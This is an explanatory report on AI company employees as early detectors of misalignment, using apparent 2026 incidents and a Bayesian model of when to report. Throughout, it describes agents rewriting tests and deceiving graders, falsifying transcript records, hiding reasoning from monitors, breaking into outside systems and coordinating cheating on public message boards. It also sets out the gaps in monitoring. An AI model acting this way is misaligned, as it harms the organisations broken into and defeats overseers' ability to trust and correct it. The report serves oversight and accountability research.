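# AI company employees as early detectors and reporters of misalignment evidence

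## Who the insiders are and what they might report

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and work with them for weeks or months before anyone outside can use them. During that time, an employee may see signs that a model is deceiving the people who run it or acting outside the limits they set. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI company who has seen non-public information about its models or practices. In 2024, a dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts made insiders' position a public policy issue. The issue became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from test environments and broke into business and government systems.

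### Misalignment, misuse, faults and misconduct

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, then report that it has repaired the program. The agent has skilfully pursued a passing score instead of the working program the engineer wanted. Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour because the model learns by trial and error from rewards, and cheating that raises the score is rewarded too. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models get better at such gaming as they grow more capable. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research, that companies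 have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

Misalignment evidence is an observation suggesting that a model has unintended aims. It can be strong or weak, and one odd episode is seldom conclusive.

In misuse, a person asks a model to do something harmful, such as plan a cyberattack, and the model complies. A model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow harmful ones more faithfully, so progress against misalignment can leave misuse unchanged or make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

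Testing will usually find an ordinary software fault, such as a rounding error in a billing program, because the fault has no aim behind it and occurs whether or not anyone is watching. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates such mistakes from misuse and misalignment, and predicts that standard safety engineering, such as testing, will drastically reduce them. Testing is less effective against misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence that models can tell a test from real use, cheat on tests of their performance, and learn to obscure their plans to cheat.

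Corporate misconduct is something people do, such as lying about test results or breaking a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose routine safety evaluation shows that a new model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user gets past its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. This case involves misconduct and a risk of misuse, but no misalignment. Despite the misconduct, Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. Misalignment can also occur without misconduct, as when a model deceives its overseers at a company where everyone has behaved properly.

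### A model's life inside the company

A model goes through training, testing, internal deployment and release, though these stages overlap and a company may return to earlier ones many times. Training engineers prepare the data, set the rewards and watch the scores. Evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Safety researchers, some of whom are called alignment researchers, study why it behaves as it does. Much of their material consists of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task and often include its step-by-step reasoning. Contractors may help with training or testing, for example by grading the model's answers or trying to break its safeguards.

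Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. The version that staff use can differ a good deal from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists coding, AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining infrastructure as uses of internal models. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.

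Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. At this stage, nearly anyone on the technical staff could witness evidence of misalignment. Software engineers assign the agents tasks and review the results, while security staff monitor access logs and network traffic for signs that an agent has accessed systems it shouldn't.

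Chief executives, chief scientists, and safety and security committees decide whether to release a model. Other staff write the safety report, or system card, that accompanies a launch. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, wrote in an *Atlantic* essay that he had overseen these reports for 12 launches. The blogger Zvi quotes the essay at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Someone who oversees these reports probably sees summaries of many teams' findings but few of the findings firsthand.

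Outside testers are a borderline case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls it a central question whether legal protection should cover people such as contractors. Wider coverage may increase accountability, but it might also require developers to build additional reporting channels and legal frameworks. In an earlier expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), some respondents wanted both contractors and third-party evaluators covered.

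### Five things an insider can do

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) is reading test transcripts from a model due to launch in three weeks. In one transcript, the model deletes log files during its task, then tells its overseers that it left them untouched. The researcher shows the transcript to her manager, who calls the behaviour an artefact, meaning that the test set-up produced it and the model has no general tendency to deceive. She thinks the manager may be right but is not sure.

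She can escalate the concern internally, taking it past her manager to a safety committee, the executives or the board, without any information leaving the company. Some OpenAI employees seem to have done this in 2026. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a *New York Times* report that staff had told executives of their worries about security protocols and model monitoring before some of the agents escaped.

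She can report to an authority, for instance by sending the transcript in confidence to a government agency. Confidential material then leaves the company, but it goes to an official who has public duties and may have the power to demand more. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who make such reports.

Employees can warn the public without disclosing confidential material. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so together in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. In September 2026, Mikita Balesni, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, posted an estimate that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, as The Standard reported in *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The post disclosed nothing about any particular model.

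Leaking means giving the material itself, without permission, to a journalist or another outsider with no official role. People disagree about what counts. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other researchers. A company spokesperson told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by the Free Press Journal (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*), the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three deny breaking any rules and say they were trying to encourage more open collaboration across the field. OpenAI did not say what the information was, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

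Finally, an employee can resign with a statement. David Robinson did so, and then said in an interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that OpenAI's level of safety and rigour was not "in the right ballpark". Such statements are often about a company's culture or pace and may contain no evidence of misalignment, but they can still put pressure on the company. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, which openly calls for more pressure of this sort, says it works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

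One person may do several of these things in turn. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 with a statement on X. A month later he told the New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

Whistleblowing, strictly defined, is an insider's report of danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A researcher who reported a worrying transcript to her own board would be a whistleblower, while a colleague who left with a general complaint about culture might not be. Newspapers use the word more loosely and apply it to most of these insiders.

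Retaliation is any penalty, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay, that an employer imposes because someone reported. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Bommasani and colleagues observe that existing protections tend to apply only when the report concerns an eligible topic and the person has followed an established procedure. Many of these protections focus on violations of law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking a clear risk without breaking any law, and the researcher's transcript, taken alone, shows no violation.

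### The argument for relying on insiders

The argument has three premises: misalignment evidence appears first inside the company, people outside cannot see it there, and the company has commercial reasons not to share it. These premises are supposed to imply that someone inside must be able to report it.

Evidence of misalignment usually appears inside the company first, because the company uses a model before the public does. Pistillo and colleagues trace the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 to internal deployment. It is less clear that a person inside is the first to notice. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, so humans review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. Models may also hide things from the people who do look. Some of the more than two dozen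 sources who spoke to Mills described advanced internal models that conceal their reasoning or write a "cover story" version of it for the monitors. The premise that employees detect misalignment early therefore has to be checked against the record of who, or what, first noticed each incident.

Kwon and Casper write that once a model is on the market, user complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny all provide information about it. When a model is deployed only inside the company, those sources are missing, and regulators learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Companies have sometimes made exceptions by agreeing to let outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.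 After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let METR staff and a contractor work from its offices for six days, according to the Free Press Journal article *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The article also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators verify the company's safety commitments.

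AI companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. Charnock and colleagues note that details of internal use could reveal proprietary workflows to competitors, and that admitting to highly autonomous models with little human oversight could draw the attention of regulators and the public. They also see an incentive to disclose, because a company that does so may earn more trust. Employees of several frontier developers told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed for security reasons. Readers can compare these statements with what each company published unprompted, how soon it did so, and what came out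 only through its staff or the press.

Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. They add that insiders remain useful even where regulators already know a good deal. For example, the US securities regulator, the SEC, has paid over $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since its whistleblower program began in 2012. Among the respondents to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, multiple experts saw whistleblower protection as an early warning system, but several doubted that it works in practice and cited past retaliation in other industries.

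Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the insider recognise the evidence, find a recipient who can act on it, and be free enough of contracts and the fear of dismissal to speak. Court records, statutes, exit agreements and the later careers of those who reported help show whether insiders can meet these conditions. The conclusion also assumes that nobody else could detect and report the evidence. Bullock and Arnold name other sources of information, including pre-release evaluations, third-party audits and incident reports, but in mid-2025 they judged that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory and was unlikely to do so soon. Other industries have gone further, and Kwon and Casper give the example of nuclear plants, where the regulator's inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. If AI companies had inspectors of that kind,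 regulators would depend much less on an insider deciding to speak.

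## What employees see first, and what they have missed

People who argue for relying on insiders assume that insiders see evidence of misalignment before anyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough dates to test that assumption. A team at OpenAI saw early signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion more than six weeks before the intrusion began, and testing continued. In other cases staff found the evidence only when they searched old records, weeks or months after the event.

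### Where warning signs appear

Scores can mislead training engineers because a model that cheats successfully seems to be improving. OpenAI gives an example in its August 2026 technical report on the intrusion. During training, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got access to it, copied it and received a reward. This would have looked like a success on a chart of scores, and OpenAI found the cheating only when it went back through the training runs after the intrusion. The same review covered messages that agents sent each other without permission. Over one training run, the more serious messages, such as those that passed on data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply, but an engineer who tracked only the overall rate of unpermitted messages would have missed this because that rate stayed roughly level.

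Safety researchers read some of a model's written reasoning, called the chain of thought, and use other models to search the rest. A warning sign can be as plain as a sentence in which the model plans to hide how it got an answer. OpenAI describes the models in the intrusion as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. Until then, however, the company had pointed its reasoning monitors mainly at the coding agents its staff used, and less at training and testing, so few people or programs were checking the reasoning where the models wrote down their plans.

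Evaluators reviewing pre-release test results look for tasks that the model solved by a forbidden route, and for tasks it should not have been able to solve at all. ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the intrusion, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's own trials. During the incident, agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Tasks that nobody can solve honestly are therefore a good place to start looking for cheating.

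Security staff might see one machine scanning others for no clear reason, or an account with permissions that nobody granted it. A human intruder would leave similar traces, so responders can fix the vulnerability and restore the service without asking what the model was trying to achieve. Automated monitors also alert on-call staff, who must decide, often quickly, whether to stop a running test.

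Engineers who use a model in their daily work may notice it doing more than they asked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post some results only on an internal channel, and it also posted them on a public website. On another occasion, without a good reason, it looked through other machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried but failed to get into colleagues' machines. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, so an employee used to them might not think to check what this one did next.

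Even a closely read transcript may be wrong in places. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the week of the intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in more than 96 of them, over 7%, an agent had deliberately made the record show a false result for one of its own actions. All were simple trials that a reader would easily notice, and the investigators saw no agent successfully alter the underlying source of the transcripts. Still, the researcher who found a model lying about deleted log files would want to check her transcript against a record that the model could not have touched.

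### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

The long-horizon model is the best case for the premise. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access under monitoring, observed behaviour that its pre-release tests had not covered, and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and restored limited access some weeks before it published its account on 20 July. It did not date the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly it noticed them. Some outsiders had already seen a piece of the evidence, a public post by the model that contained a useful technique. Several people working on the same problem adopted the technique before OpenAI took the post down. They saw it as a good idea from a competitor and had no way of knowing that the model had broken its instructions by sharing it.

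Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI, whose models were behind it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials the next day, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had seen an attacker take the same credentials. OpenAI went public on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI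 had heard about it.

Yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that people inside OpenAI had seen related behaviour weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

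These signs came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Insiders therefore saw the behaviour first, when acting on it might have prevented the attack. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at the time of the message board's existence or of the significance of agents communicating with each other. It also concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The weak points were recognising the signs and escalating them, and the employees who saw the first signs may not have thought they had anything to report.

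Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and it published the account on 30 July. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since it had told the models that they had no internet access. OpenAI, by contrast, called its own models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

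An attentive employee reading test runs at random would have been unlikely to find the break-ins. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found a break-in in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing even one. Nothing in the results had prompted a closer look, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

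In a similar case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia). OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, about four weeks later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

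Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 24 September, Australian time. He said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that the incident might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is the strongest support in the 2026 record for the claim that outsiders depend on the company, but the four weeks of silence show that they gain little while the company waits to tell them what it knows.

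Outsiders were more successful at detecting agent activity on a German-language wiki for programmers. From May, OpenAI agents used its pages as a message board to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding their behaviour. *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters account published by NDTV, reports that two independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents in late August while searching the open web for this kind of activity. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June.

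OpenAI staff also seem to have known about the incident before the researchers published. Activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from OpenAI-linked web addresses, and the researchers took this as a sign that employees had found it and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone or discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published, and said that its disclosure practices needed to expand (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki*, 2026). Within days, six groups of independent investigators had found more than 10 other websites that OpenAI's agents had used (PYMNTS, *Independent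 Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*).

The table counts days from the start of each incident. Where a company gave only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| Incident | Began | Developer found it | Public learned of it | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | No date given | No date given | 20 July | OpenAI |
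| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July from the victim (5 days); 21 July from OpenAI (10 days) | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs |
| Earliest Anthropic break-in | April | 24 July (85–114 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | August, by the 12th (43–54 days) | 24 September (97 days) | OpenAI |
| German wiki | May | No date given | 4 September (96–126 days) | Unclear: moderators deleted pages in June |

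In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the first detection came from a search of old records, and the Hugging Face incident prompted both searches. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might still have found it by following up its own 19 July alert. Without the discovery of the attack, Anthropic would have had less reason to search when it did.

This record is biased in two directions. A company that catches a problem within an hour and fixes it may never announce it, so published cases probably make insiders look slower than they are. The record also omits incidents that nobody has found yet, which biases it the other way. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing agent activity back to November 2025, and any old case it finds will lengthen the known delays. There may be many such cases. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had documented dozens of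 incidents across the major AI companies before most of the cases in this record came to light, and it has asked companies to log incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation.

### Why fewer people see the evidence

When work is divided among teams, each employee sees only part of the evidence. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and security responders came across it in June, but in July the leaders who could have connected the two sightings did not know what the board meant. A researcher who saw agents leaving each other notes might have thought it curious, or a security responder a nuisance. Someone who knew what both had seen, and knew about the rise in cheating during training, would have had more reason to worry. OpenAI has since promised a single procedure for misalignment incidents that will specify which behaviours require escalation, which teams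 must take part and who may halt an experiment.

Employees can also miss evidence when companies share work. Anthropic ran its tests in an environment owned by an outside firm, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. Neither company knew, so an Anthropic evaluator who read that a model had reached a "target" could reasonably have assumed the target was fictional, as the model often did.

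Security measures can further limit what employees see. By late July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack and had begun moving its copies into restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution, but it means fewer researchers can run the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour.

The volume of work matters even more. Agents, including about 30,000 at Anthropic, now do research and engineering that people would once have done, so each person sees a smaller share of it. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age. A person reading one run a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to read one billion. OpenAI is using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of data on roughly 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Its employees see what those models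 flag, so if the models miss a kind of misbehaviour or judge it too leniently, employees may never have the chance to report it.

Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to read, and not only in the unreleased ones that sources described to Mills. Nolan reports that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, it found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Losing this evidence would be serious, because the METR and Redwood investigators learned why agents had joined the Hugging Face attack by reading their reasoning. The most common motive was to work out how the test's automatic scorer operated in order to trick it. An observer who saw only the agents' actions might have mistaken the attack for ordinary data theft.

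### Automated monitors and outside evaluators

Better monitoring can make up for some of this. OpenAI says it is extending its reasoning monitors to training and testing, aiming to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. Under a new rule, if on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, on-call staff could let a test continue because nothing clearly required them to stop it.

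OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the models' intentions were so explicit, but OpenAI built the system after learning what to look for. Its tests on the long-horizon model have the same limitation, since they replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before and missed only minor ones, but a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. The method also depends on readable reasoning, and within weeks of announcing the expansion, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was becoming less readable.

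Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during testing, with an alarm that went off if a model used the internet in unintended ways. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had allowed the company to warn the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, the warning had taken 83 days. One fast warning is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable. Some of the improvement came from a change of policy as well as from the alarm. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened.

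Outside evaluators who work inside a company could spot things that employees have stopped noticing, and they do not depend on the company for their salaries. The METR and Redwood team counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack, and it documented how agents had tried to disguise their cheating. But OpenAI decided what the team could examine. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July and left out the activity in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The team therefore could not investigate why nobody had acted on the warnings of 26 May and 27 June, which is the most important question for a reader concerned with insiders.

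David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that evaluators have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access to it. He would prefer dozens of fully independent people with as much time and access as they need. Anthropic has been discussing a broader arrangement with METR for its own three incidents, which would give METR all the transcripts and some access to the models. METR could then check whether Anthropic's two-day search had missed anything.

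## How sure an employee must be before reporting

An employee who sees an early sign, as OpenAI staff did with the agents' message board, has to estimate how likely it is that the model is misaligned and decide how likely it must be before she tells someone. That threshold depends on whom she tells.

### Four explanations for one transcript

The safety researcher in the running example has a transcript in which an unreleased model falsely denies deleting log files. Misalignment would explain this, but so would a faulty test. A software tool may have returned an error message even though the deletion went through, in which case the model gave an honest account based on wrong information. The prompt may also have set up a scene in which a devious AI was the natural role, since models learn from a lot of fiction. Or the false denial may be due to chance, because models choose their words partly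 at random, and over thousands of transcripts even a model with no tendency to deceive will sometimes write something false.

Repeating the task many times helps separate chance from a stable tendency, but it won't reveal a broken tool that fails the same way each time. To check for one, the employee can repair the tool and compare the results, or give the task to an earlier model that staff have used for a year without trouble. If the earlier model also gives a false account, the test is the most likely cause, although two models with similar training could share the same fault.

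An employee can test whether a model is role-playing by removing anything in the prompt that hints at a story and checking whether the model still deceives. Prompts can greatly change a model's behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for its coding product. That helps customers, but a model that behaves well only under detailed instructions may still have the tendency to break in.

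A second reader, preferably one who has not heard the employee's theory, can catch a misreading. An AI model is a poor substitute. The METR and Redwood investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, to read most of their material, and Greenblatt reports that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

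### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that 2% of models at this stage of development have a general tendency to deceive. Suppose also that 60% of those misaligned models would produce a transcript like hers somewhere in this set of tests, and that 5% of sound models would do so too, because of a faulty test, role-play or chance. The probability that her model is misaligned is then:

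(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 20%

At the same rates, 20 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and 12 of those show the sign. Of the 980 sound models, 49 show it. So 12 of the 61 models with the sign are misaligned. Misaligned models are 12 times as likely to show the sign, but sound models are so much more common that they account for most of the cases.

A second sign raises the figure a good deal if it is independent, meaning that whatever might have caused a false alarm the first time does not affect the second. A sign from a different task, written by another team and using other tools, would be nearly independent. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by 12 (60% divided by 5%), so odds of 1 to 49 become 12 to 49 after one sign and 144 to 49 after two.

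Running the original test again is much less informative. If most false alarms come from a flaw in the test, a sound model that has shown the sign once might show it again 50% of the time, compared with 60% for a misaligned model. A second positive result would then raise the odds of misalignment by a factor of only 1.2. If the flaw produces the sign every time in any model, even a hundred repetitions would not change the odds.

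| What the researcher finds (invented numbers) | Chance that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 20% |
| The sign again in one independent test | 75% |
| The sign again in two independent tests | 97% |
| No sign in an independent second test | 9% |
| The sign again in the same test, where sound models repeat it half the time | 23% |
| The sign again in the same test, where any model would repeat it | 20% |

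The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two models, and many were reading the same message board, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. Two earlier episodes in OpenAI's report add more evidence, since they happened during tasks unrelated to ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack. On 8 May, an agent in training that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to break into an internal store of software packages to reach the internet. On 12 May, in another training run, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note in the same store asking other agents to upload it.

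The formula also shows where the researcher and her manager may disagree. If he thinks that only 0.2% of models at this stage are misaligned, the same transcript raises his estimate to about 2%. For someone who starts at 10%, it raises the estimate to 57%. They may also disagree about the 5% of sound models assumed to produce such transcripts. When the manager calls the behaviour an artefact, he is in effect claiming that this share is much higher. If it is 20%, her estimate drops from 20% to about 6%. She can investigate his claim by running earlier models through the same tests.

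She must also count how many transcripts she searched. Suppose a sound model gives a false account in one transcript out of 1,000, and a misaligned model in one out of 100. Someone who reads 1,000 transcripts will find at least one such account in about 63% of sound models and in nearly all misaligned ones. Finding at least one case therefore raises a 2% starting probability of misalignment only to about 3%. The number of cases she found would be more informative.

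### The costs of a false alarm and of silence

Reporting makes sense when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the model is misaligned, exceeds the harm from a false alarm, multiplied by the chance that the model is sound. To use invented numbers again, suppose a mistaken internal report wastes five working days and releasing a deceptive model does damage equivalent to losing 1,000 working days. The researcher should then report internally if she puts the chance of misalignment above about 0.5%. Even if her report had only a one in ten chance of changing anything, the threshold would be about 5%, still far below her estimate of 20%.

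A mistaken public accusation does much more harm. It can damage the company and her colleagues, end her career there, and make people less willing to believe the next employee who raises an alarm. If that harm is equivalent to losing 2,000 working days, she would need to be about 67% sure before going public.

The second threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If the damage were equivalent to 20,000 working days, the threshold for even a public accusation would be about 9%. But she should count only the harm that going public would prevent and a quieter report would not. That difference may be small while a safety committee might still act, and it grows if the committee has already ignored her. What she claims also matters, because at 20% confidence she would probably be wrong to say "this model deceives its developers", but she could truthfully say "I found one worrying transcript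 and nobody has repeated the test". Whether the law would protect her is a separate matter, because statutes set their own standards of belief.

The events of 2026 give some idea of the consequences of reporting and of staying silent. OpenAI teams "failed to raise alarms" in late May, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. In July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own computing infrastructure. The delay also affected training. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. By comparison, when OpenAI paused its cyber tests in early July, the pause lasted about two days. A report in May might have changed nothing, but it would have caused little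 disruption.

When employees report at 20% confidence, four out of five reports are false alarms, and a committee that receives hundreds of them may stop reading carefully. The researcher can reduce this risk by doing the quickest checks first, attaching the transcript and giving her estimate. With three weeks until launch, she would do better to report while the slower checks run than to wait for them to finish.

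### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, on evidence that could hardly have settled the question. He had been testing LaMDA for discriminatory language and hate speech, and what it said about its rights and fears convinced him. He took the claim to managers, who looked into it and rejected it. In June he went to the *Washington Post* and published an edited record of his conversations with the model. Most experts who commented also rejected the claim. Google said there was no evidence for it and a good deal against it, and in July dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

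Sentience differs from misalignment, but the same reasoning about evidence applies to both. Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it said yes. A model trained on human conversation would probably give that answer whether or not it felt anything. The answer is about as likely under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule, more conversations of the same kind could not have strengthened his case.

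The *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, in effect tested a different prompt when she asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person. It replied that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said that she had never treated it as a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. But this explains his own conversations just as well. Taking the matter to his managers was a small step, and they could check his claim, but he was wrong to tell the public that the question was settled.

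### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models

A disagreement like the one between the researcher and her manager took place in public in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its models' three break-ins to a "configuration error". That explains the break-ins fairly well, given what the models had been told about internet access. But Anthropic also disclosed that the models had received their usual safety training, so a lack of that training can't be the cause.

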